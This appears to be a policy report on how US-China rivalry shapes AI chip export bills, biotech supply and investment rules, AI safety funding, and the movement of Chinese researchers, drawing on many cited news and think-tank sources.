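There are practical reasons to believe BIO's members about the difficulty, although they had an incentive to stress it because Congress was debating the BIOSECURE Act at the time. A new factory needs test runs and approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and changing contractors during a clinical trial can disrupt the continuity of the data. Other suppliers are also short of space. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy BioPlan Associates, 49 per cent of respondents had trouble finding a manufacturer with room to grow mammalian cells, which many modern drugs require, up from 39 per cent in 2024. Even the NSCEB, which wants American companies to leave WuXi AppTec, reported the members' estimate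 that developing alternatives would take at least eight years.

Customers do not seem to have left so far. WuXi AppTec raised its full-year forecast during the months when the Pentagon listed it and the court intervened. The long transition gives drug makers time to switch suppliers safely, but it also lets them delay and then ask Congress for more time, as defence suppliers did with rare earths.

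### The three chip bills

The fiscal 2027 act was nearly complete in early December 2026 but not yet law. On 4 December Eastland reported that negotiators had agreed to include three bills on AI chips: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The day before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last consent they needed. Eastland's anonymous sources expected the negotiators to release the full text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the act and send it to the president.

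The House had passed its own version of the defence act in July, by 216 votes to 212, without the chip measures. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that on 23 November a ban on selling China the most powerful chips was still only part of a proposed Senate amendment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, however, approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs the bills.

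AI OVERWATCH would limit the executive branch's freedom to license chip sales to China and a few other countries. In June the committee's chairman, Brian Mast (2026), proposed two levels of control in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The Commerce Department would have to refuse all sales of data-centre chips above a set level of performance. Nvidia's H200 falls below that level, while its newer Blackwell chips exceed it. For less powerful chips, the department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a sale. It would also have to certify that the buyer would not help the Chinese military and that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips.

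The negotiators' version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. An earlier version had a two-year ban, according to an article that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). The December version also aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres, a practice the Commerce Department had begun to restrict in November.

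FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, compares the 30-day review to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. That comparison suggests the review may be weak, because Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to block a sale, which the president can veto, and it has never stopped an arms sale this way. The written certifications may matter more, because officials would have to defend them later if the chips reached the Chinese military.

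Opponents think the review would do harm even if Congress never blocked a sale. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Say no to veto* (2026) argues that it would add legislative gridlock to already complicated rules. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the White House opposed all three chip bills in August. President Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, and *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as writing Trump's policy into law. The disagreement may therefore be less about what China can buy than about who decides, although the White House could also object to parts of the other two bills.

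The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smugglers. Representative Bill Huizenga's text (2026), in another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips had gone somewhere they should not. A company could, for example, allow regular inspections or use software that times a chip's replies to a computer at a known location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The text does not require a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely, and it lets the department waive the rules if they would put American companies at an undue disadvantage.

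The Semiconductor Industry Association called such checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia then weakened that objection by announcing, four days before Eastland's report, that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install Nvidia software that can track where processors are. This suggests that tracking works for customers who cooperate, but it is weaker evidence about smugglers, who will try to disable the software or falsify its location data.

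The third bill, the U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, deals with the machines that make chips. Its main targets are foreign suppliers, especially the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. As introduced in April, the bill would work in stages:

1. Within 60 days, US officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories to control.
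2. They ask allied governments to adopt matching restrictions.
3. After 150 days, or up to 240 with a waiver, they apply American rules directly to equipment from any country that has not done so. The legal basis is the American technology inside the machines.

The December version is slightly less strict on equipment makers, who would need American permission to repair restricted machines already in China. An earlier version would have banned such repairs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the controls as nearly permanent because an administration could no longer change them at will, but that is probably too strong, since the April text expires after five years.

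Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, argues more broadly against all three bills. He voted for the fiscal 1999 defence act, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies had helped China to improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

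The satellite case is a valid warning, but the Huawei figures do not show that export controls caused the growth. China was trying to replace foreign technology long before the main chip controls, and demand for AI chips has risen everywhere. The controls may still have made Chinese buyers turn to Huawei sooner. The MATCH Act's drafters tried to reduce this risk by focusing on equipment that China cannot yet make in large numbers to a comparable standard. Officials would have to identify that equipment correctly, and China's factories will keep improving.

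The Chinese embassy objected to the bills in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a spokesman who accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and science.

### How much do the acts say about safety?

The defence acts also contain provisions on the risks of AI, though most of them tell officials to study a problem or make a plan. The main examples since fiscal 2019 are these:

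| Fiscal year | Restrictions affecting China | Provisions on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Export licensing, investment reviews, limits on Chinese materials | AI commission, with risk as one of its subjects |
| 2021 | Section 1260H list | Voluntary risk framework for developers |
| 2025 | Further limits on Pentagon purchases | Statement of policy on human control of nuclear decisions |
| 2026 | BIOSECURE Act, outbound investment limits, ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon systems | Pentagon committee on future AI; security standards for AI contractors |
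| 2027 (not yet law) | Three chip bills | Pentagon strategy and senior official for threats from AI |

The fiscal 2025 act makes it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This puts into law part of what the AI commission proposed four years earlier. The provision sets no penalties or inspections, so it depends on the armed forces to comply. It matters mainly because it makes a later change of policy more visible and harder to defend.

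In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). The committee is to consider the risks and what rivals are doing, and report to Congress in early 2027. For the fiscal 2027 act, senators proposed a strategy for using AI to find and fix software flaws, and proposed making a senior official responsible for hostile uses of AI, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills.

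The restrictions on China have much more force than the AI risk provisions. A company that breaks export rules can face fines and criminal charges, and a listed company can lose contracts. None of the AI risk provisions in the table requires a company to test a model before releasing it to the public. The security standards for AI contractors come closest to a safety constraint, because Pentagon suppliers will have to spend money to meet them. Congress was mainly concerned about theft and tampering by foreign governments, so in this case rivalry led to an extra precaution.

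Political agreement seems to explain the imbalance better than the idea that rules on civilian AI don't belong in a defence bill. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, so they naturally give it most of the duties. But Congress also added rules on chip exports and drug makers' suppliers to the bill, and those committees do not normally handle either subject. The chip bills had nearly unanimous support in a House committee. The FRONTIER Act, which would set safety standards for powerful AI models, has sponsors from both parties, but one of them was still revising its outline in November 2026.

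Members of Congress may find it easier to agree on restricting China than on regulating American companies, which have employees and lobbyists in their districts. That would produce the same imbalance even if no member thought safety rules would help China. Better evidence that the rivalry has an effect would be a safety bill with similar committee support that negotiators removed because they feared it would slow American companies.

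## How does the rivalry direct investment?

Private money pays for almost all American AI development. It comes from the revenues of a few large technology companies and from investors in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese technology companies also pay for most of their own data centres, but the state adds capital and has more influence over where it goes. The two countries' money is harder to separate in biotechnology, because foreign drug makers have become one of the main sources of funding for Chinese laboratories.

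### Paying for AI

The best-known comparison, in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), puts private investment in AI during 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. This overstates the gap because "private investment" covers only money that investors put into AI companies. It omits what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend out of revenue on data centres. It also omits much of the Chinese state's money, so Stanford HAI warns that the figure probably understates China's total.

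The gap in data-centre spending is narrower. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan as much as $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026). The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure, about twice as much as in 2025, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The government funding figures below come from Stanford HAI.

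| Measure | United States | China | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Investors' money going into AI companies |
| Capital spending, 2026 plans and forecasts | Up to $725 billion | $139 billion | US: all capital spending by four companies. China: AI infrastructure at 13 listed companies |
| Government money | $20.4 billion (2013–2024) | $184 billion (2000–2023) | US: AI contracts and grants. China: investments in AI companies by state-backed guidance funds |

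The Chinese total depends heavily on which companies it includes. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is not publicly listed, so Rhodium's count probably excludes it. ByteDance has discussed spending up to $70 billion in 2026, although The Straits Times' sources called the number preliminary. Adding that amount to Rhodium's total gives about $209 billion, still under a third of the American plan. Bloomberg's estimate for China's leading internet companies is much lower, at nearly $66 billion, according to World Journal's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 中企主要投向硬體* (2026). Each dollar also buys more in China, because data centres cost much less to build there.

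State money does not close the gap either. Even if China's guidance funds had spent their whole $184 billion in one year, they would have spent less than American private investors did in 2025.

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese companies can keep spending at this rate. Rhodium found that revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8 per cent of their 2026 spending. China's AI models together earn about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, thinks a shortage of finance will probably matter more in the long run than a shortage of chips. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

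The investment bank Jefferies is less worried. American cloud companies have to recoup their investment largely by selling access to AI models, whereas Tencent and Alibaba can also use AI to sell more advertising, improve shopping recommendations and cut their own development costs. Jefferies calculated that capital spending over the year to June 2026 came to 111 per cent of cloud revenue at the Chinese companies and 119 per cent at the American ones, according to the financial news site 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

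The next quarter's results partly supported the pessimists. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, and its free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) fell to minus 69 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion. But Google's free cash flow also turned negative that quarter, and Tencent attributed part of its shortfall to unusually large prepayments for computing power. American companies still have easier access to credit. The biggest raised a net $233 billion from bonds in the first seven months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

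### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund uses a limited amount of state money to attract other investors into a field that the government favours. One such fund, the National Emerging Industry Venture Capital Guidance Fund of 2015, helped to launch the cancer drug company Lepu Biopharma:

1. The central government put money into a national parent fund.
2. The parent fund invested in smaller funds, whose managers raised the rest of their capital elsewhere. The other investors in such funds are typically state-owned companies, banks, local governments and private firms.
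3. One of these smaller funds backed Lepu Biopharma.
4. Lepu listed its shares in Hong Kong, which gives early investors a way to sell and recover their money.

Lepu later released a new kind of antibody-drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a toxic drug into cancer cells. *U.S. vs. China*, a comparison by the US biotechnology commission (NSCEB), presents this as a success for the method. It is hard to tell from one company whether the state money was necessary, because private investors were also investing heavily in Chinese biotechnology at the time.

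Many guidance funds fail. By the peak in 2021, officials had announced around 1,800 funds that aimed to raise more than $1.5 trillion in total, but many raised far less. The NSCEB blames risk-averse partners and illicit use of the money. The risk aversion is understandable, because officials may have to answer for losing state money on a young company but are not blamed for backing a mature one that could have borrowed from a bank. Local governments also want their funds to bring factories to their own districts, which narrows the choice of companies and discourages private investors.

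Beijing has tried to fix these problems. In January 2025 the State Council told officials to tolerate normal losses on individual investments and to stop setting up funds merely to lure businesses. A new national venture fund, announced later that year, is planned to run for 20 years, long enough for a drug to reach the market. It has announced investments in biomedicine and in brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a machine.

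### Paying for biotechnology

Venture funding for Chinese drug companies fell from $11.7 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2025, counting deals up to early December, according to Zercher (2026) in *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook. Foreign investors in particular have withdrawn. Zercher thinks the likely causes are caution about geopolitics and the appeal of quicker profits in AI. He also points out that biotechnology funding fell around the world, so the rivalry can explain only part of the drop. American biotechnology start-ups still raise several times as much as Chinese ones, but money was tight for them too. *From Volatility to Vitality* (2026), a review of the life sciences market by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes venture investment as restrained throughout 2025.

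The United States has a large lead in public research funding. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, spends close to $50 billion a year. China's National Natural Science Foundation had about 36 billion yuan ($5 billion) in 2024 for all the sciences. This comparison understates China's public spending, because ministries, provinces and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also fund biological research, and no published total combines these budgets.

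Licensing now brings Chinese drug developers more cash than venture capital does. In a licensing deal, a foreign company pays for the right to develop or sell a drug that a Chinese company discovered. The widely quoted total of about $136 billion for 2025 comes from PharmCube, a Chinese data provider, which counted 157 deals worth $135.7 billion, up from 94 deals worth $51.9 billion in 2024. *China's Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025* (Valencia) and *Chinese Drugmakers Strike Record $136 Billion in Cross-Border Licensing Deals* (Caixin, 2026) both report these numbers.

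Most of that money may never change hands. Buyers paid $7.0 billion upfront, about 5 per cent of the total. The rest consists of milestone payments, which fall due if a drug passes a trial or wins approval, and royalties on future sales (The Financial Express, *China biotech licensing boom to hit record in 2026 as pipeline swells*, 2026). PharmCube's total covers new drugs and technology platforms from mainland companies and excludes vaccines and generics. PharmaSource's *China Biopharma Out-Licensing Surges to Record $137.7B in 2025* (2026) gives a slightly higher total of $137.7 billion for Greater China. Both totals include buyers from every country, not just the United States.

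Even so, the upfront payments were more than twice the venture funding that Chinese drug companies received in 2025, and they are growing. China's drug regulator said in September 2026 that the year's deals were already worth more than $120 billion, with over $10 billion paid upfront, according to Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026).

### The American limits on investment in China

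Until 2023 the US government could block many Chinese investments in American companies but had no general power to review American investments in Chinese ones. President Biden ordered controls on such investments in August 2023, and Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. The rules cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. They require American investors to notify Treasury of some deals and prohibit others. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

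The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act put the system into law in December 2025 as part of the fiscal 2026 defence act. It added supercomputing and hypersonic systems (very fast missiles and aircraft) to the technologies covered, and allowed Treasury to add others that help a rival's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber forces. Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) notes that the earlier rules already applied to some biological AI, banning investment in systems trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10²⁴ computing operations.

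On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed applying its new power to biotechnology as a whole. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026), the draft would prohibit covered investments in Chinese companies that develop drugs, vaccines, cell and gene therapies, biofuels, DNA sequencing equipment or automated laboratories, among other things. An investor who broke the rule could face a fine of up to twice the value of the deal, and Treasury could force a sale. In early December 2026 the proposal was not yet in force. Treasury was taking comments until 7 December and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027.

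The same draft would tighten the rules on AI. National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* says the draft would bar most American investment in Chinese AI companies, however much computing power they use. Treasury argues that computing power no longer separates advanced models from ordinary ones, because developers have found other ways to improve them.

Treasury's biotechnology proposal would still allow licensing deals. Jones Day's *Treasury Draft Regulations Would Prohibit Certain U.S. Investments in Biotech Sector* (2026) advises clients to focus instead on joint ventures, acquisitions and "NewCos". A NewCo is a new company that takes over the rights to a set of drugs, often while the Chinese developer keeps some of the shares. Valencia counted nine such deals in 2025. The proposal would therefore block a kind of investment that foreigners had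 already largely abandoned, but not licensing, which involves more money. Legal 500 reports that a pending bill, the Biotech Investment National Security Act, would extend the screening to licensing.

Treasury admits that its restrictions could themselves damage national security if they led to "significant public health risks" or hurt American companies, according to BioSpace's *US explores China biotech restrictions, exempts licensing deals*. A week earlier, Beijing had announced limits on transferring ownership of some biotechnologies, including cell and gene therapies, but like Washington, it exempted licensing deals. Both governments want to keep control of biotechnology, but neither has been willing to stop trade that its own companies depend on.

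### How much goes to safety?

Neither government publishes a national total for spending on AI safety, but the budgets of public testing institutes give some idea of the scale. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Four American companies plan capital spending in 2026 of more than 70,000 times that amount. A large gap is to be expected, because testing a model costs far less than building the data centres to train it, and developers also do their own safety work. But Britain, which has a much smaller AI industry, gives its AI Security Institute about £66 million a year, which suggests that the American institute could put much more money to use.

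China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025 as a network of existing universities and state institutes. It has no known public budget, but this doesn't mean that spending is zero, because whatever its members spend on testing is hidden inside their own accounts.

Britain's larger budget fits the idea that countries in a race neglect testing. However, British ministers also saw AI safety as a way to gain diplomatic influence, and hosted the first international summit on it in 2023, so Britain's example alone can't show whether the idea is correct.

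AI companies rarely report safety spending separately from other research spending. OpenAI, however, made a measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who helped to lead that work, resigned in May 2024. He said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Leike was well placed to know, but he was in a dispute with OpenAI and this is only his side. He blamed products, eight months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition an urgent concern in Silicon Valley.

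Other measures show attention rather than money. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on capability tests, but that reporting on responsible AI, a broad category that includes safety, is still patchy. Chinese researchers published 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 against 394 by Americans, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026). Private investors put 23 times as much into American AI companies as into Chinese ones, so more money for AI does not necessarily produce more published research on its risks. The count does not measure the papers' quality or include what companies learn but do not publish.

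Spending on biosafety is even harder to compare, because laboratories pay for ventilation, protective equipment and training out of their general budgets and neither government adds up these costs. In drug development, part of the investment pays for safety testing, since clinical trials are designed to test for harm as well as benefit. Chinese companies and researchers registered more than 2,900 trials of new drugs in 2025. Licensing contracts strengthen the link between investment and safety, because most milestone payments depend on clinical progress or a regulator's approval. One Chinese developer received $10 million when its cancer drug was cleared for trials in the United States. Investment in AI companies usually doesn't depend on such conditions. The contracts also don't protect against laboratory leaks, because research on dangerous viruses seldom leads to a product that a drug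 company would license.

### Would the money have come anyway?

Commercial motives can explain most of the spending on AI. Judging from Rhodium's comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn around $100 billion a year, and the largest American companies would be competing for that market even if China had no AI industry. ByteDance expects to pay for much of its expansion from its 2025 profit of about $50 billion. These investments may turn out badly, but investors have overbuilt railways and telephone networks without a foreign rival.

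The rivalry has more influence on what Chinese companies buy. Tencent's managers expect the latest American chip restrictions to speed up development of a domestic supply chain, according to *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), from the financial news site 中财网. Alibaba's finance chief said on a results call that the company's plan for 2030 had always relied on chips from its own subsidiary. He had reason to play down the damage from the restrictions. But if he is right, Alibaba would have moved to Chinese chips anyway, and American policy changed only how fast it moved and perhaps how much it spent.

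American AI companies also use the rivalry to argue for their own interests. According to JPMorganChase, leading firms have told Washington that limits on exports and investment reduce the revenue they need to stay ahead. A company has reason to make this argument whether or not fear of China affects its budget.

Western drug makers license drugs from Chinese laboratories despite the rivalry, because their own patents are expiring and they want to spend less on research. Zercher cites an industry estimate that a company can save 12 to 18 months by starting human trials in China instead of the United States. Political tension threatens these deals, so it can hardly be their cause.

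The rivalry probably affects public investment most through China's guidance funds, since self-reliance is one of the aims of the plans they serve. There is less evidence that it has increased American public investment. A year after the NSCEB called for at least $15 billion, its review found that Congress still had not adopted a national biotechnology strategy. Congress had provided $400 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 for a network of shared biomanufacturing plants, but none of the three announced so far was operating. In the year after the NSCEB's call, Congress did pass restrictions in the BIOSECURE Act and the COINS Act. Restrictions cost the federal budget very little, which may be why fear of China has led Congress to adopt them faster than it has funded investment.

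If most of the money is commercial, better relations between Washington and Beijing would not by themselves move much of it towards safety.

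## How does the rivalry affect where scientists work?

Talented Chinese AI students commonly used to earn a degree at home, then move to the United States for a doctorate and a job. Most of those who did are still there, but a growing share of younger Chinese researchers never leave China. Policies in both countries have contributed to this, as have better Chinese universities and companies, which would have kept more people at home even if relations had stayed friendly.

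### Where leading AI researchers train and work

The best counts use researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a large yearly AI conference that accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference and recorded where each had earned a first degree (a rough guide to nationality) and where each worked. Its *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* repeats the exercise for 2022. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applies the same method to a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference.

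| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The number of leading researchers working in America has probably grown, even though the American share has fallen. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025, and the Chinese total grew much faster than the American one. The sample may also overstate China's strength. The Economist points out that Chinese universities reward conference papers with promotions, while much of America's best talent works in secretive companies that publish little.

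Researchers who had already settled in America have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Newer graduates seem more willing to go home. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from any foreign country, the share who had returned rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025.

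American employers still rely heavily on Chinese graduates. About 35 per cent of the 2025 authors at US institutions earned their first degree in China, as many as earned it in the US.

DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese company can get without foreign training. In an update for the Hoover Institution (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose past affiliations they found, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. The share was almost the same a year earlier, when there were 223 authors.

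Johnston and Zegart also found that most of the 80 authors with American experience are now in China, and they treat this as a failure of US retention. The sample can't support that conclusion because people who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China. A study of Google's authors would find the opposite.

Biology has no equivalent conference, so the evidence on life scientists is rougher. In 2018 a Shanghai recruitment company estimated that 250,000 of the two million Chinese who had returned home over the previous six years worked in the life sciences, though many of the 250,000 were not leading researchers. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) used the addresses on scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese origin in every field, including biology. About 900 left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Roughly two-thirds of those who left in 2021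 went to mainland China or Hong Kong. Departures rose partly because there were more Chinese scientists in the United States.

### How China recruits and holds on to people

In 2008 China started the Thousand Talents Plan, which paid scientists abroad to move to China or work there part-time. Officials stopped publicising the plan after American investigators began to treat membership as a warning sign. A successor, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing.

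The grants may matter more than the pay. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the branch of China's Thousand Talents programme for younger scientists. Those who returned to China then published about 28 per cent more papers than comparable colleagues who stayed abroad, largely because they had more funding and bigger teams. The programme attracted good scientists but seldom the very best.

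China's K visa, available since 1 October 2025, is for young foreigners in science and technology. Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree but no job offer, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025). According to TRT World's *China rolls out K-visa targeting global talents as Trump tightens H‑1B access* (2025), Beijing announced the K visa more than a month before President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee on 19 September for new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. Commentators still often describe the K visa as a reply to the fee. The K visa may not bring in many people. Unemployment among young Chinese was close to 18 per cent when the visa became available, and some of them told reporters for Fast Company's *China's K-visa aims to poach foreign tech workers from the U.S* that they feared the extra competition.

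Beijing is also making it harder for its own experts to leave. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). In September it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval too, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who could not say how many people the limits cover.

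State Council Order 841, a published regulation, came into force on 15 September 2026. It lets ministries stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials cannot use it against people solely because of their job or employer, according to Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026). The immigration authority says normal travel will continue. The reported approval system seems broader, because it applies to engineers who have broken no rule.

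### American visas and research rules

Several recent American measures make it harder for Chinese scientists to work in the United States, but only some of them are about China:

| Measure | What it does | Aimed at China? |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential proclamation, 2020 | Bars graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese military-civil fusion | Yes |
| Research security rules, from 2021 | Make federal grant applicants disclose foreign ties and stay out of "malign" talent programmes | Mainly |
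| H-1B fee, 2025 | Charged $100,000 for new visas until courts struck it down; officials proposed a $103,265 fee in August 2026 | No |
| Student visa rule, July 2026 | Limits student visas to four years | No |
| Immigrant visa pause, August 2026 | Postpones interviews worldwide | No |

The new H-1B fee would apply to visas subject to the yearly cap, according to Xinhua's *U.S. State Department pauses immigrant visa applications worldwide* (2026). Universities are exempt from that cap, so companies would pay most of the fees. The four-year limit is harder on universities, because many doctorates take longer. According to Quaggin's *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (2026), the administration says the limit will reduce visa fraud and strengthen national security, but legal experts condemned it.

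A comparison with India suggests that general immigration policy explains much of the recent fall in student numbers. American consulates issued 34 per cent fewer student visas to Chinese citizens in May to August 2025 than a year earlier, but 62 per cent fewer to Indians, although American officials see China, not India, as the rival. These figures come from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, and were reported in ChinaTechNews' *Indian students hit hardest US visas fall 62 percent, twice than China* (2026). Suspicion of China also has an effect. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

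The US government briefly went further and restricted which AI models foreigners could use. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order under export-control law, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everybody rather than sort its users by nationality.

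The order covered people of every nationality, and as Anthropic understood it, the government was acting on a safety problem. Users could apparently get round a safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software flaws. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said officials had described it only verbally. The two sides were also in a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, so the case is poor evidence about China. It does show that an order of this kind can bar a company's foreign-born safety researchers from the system they are supposed to test.

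### What the investigations did to scientists

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic spying and theft of trade secrets for China. In many of the cases against academics, prosecutors instead alleged offences such as failing to disclose Chinese funding on a grant application. *MIT Technology Review* built a database of the cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of about 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that about a quarter had been convicted. Some of the best-known cases failed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest.

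The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022, saying that it had created a harmful perception of bias. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a separate, quieter campaign. It questioned universities about some 250 scientists, more than 100 of whom lost their jobs.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and some of the researchers who ran it belonged to a group that campaigned against the investigations. But Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona also surveyed scientists who were not Chinese, and found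 that 42 per cent of the Chinese scientists felt racially profiled by the government, against 9 per cent of the others.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to compare people with ethnically Chinese names to others, before and after US-China relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese group became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the country became 2 to 6 per cent less productive. The study measures the effect of the whole period of tension, including visa delays and public hostility, so its results don't show how much the prosecutions contributed.

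A study of the NIH campaign comes closer to isolating the effect of investigations. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared Americans who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, and the drop was larger for influential papers. It was also larger in fields that had depended more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, as one would expect if the investigations were the cause. However, the last two years of the data overlap with the pandemic, which disrupted work with China more than work elsewhere.

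### Theft, military use and lost talent

The security argument is based on real cases. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI computing systems while he was working with Chinese start-ups. In 2018 Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal research on cancer treatments for a company in China. Some Chinese universities also do large amounts of weapons research, and a visiting student from one of them may learn something useful without breaking any law. Prosecution can't prevent that, so there is a reasonable case for screening people in advance.

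Critics mostly object to the breadth of the restrictions. In a Quincy Institute brief, *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) accepts tighter controls in sensitive dual-use fields but argues that much wider ones send talent elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to do without the United States. The historical example critics cite most often is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States suspected of communism and deported in 1955. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

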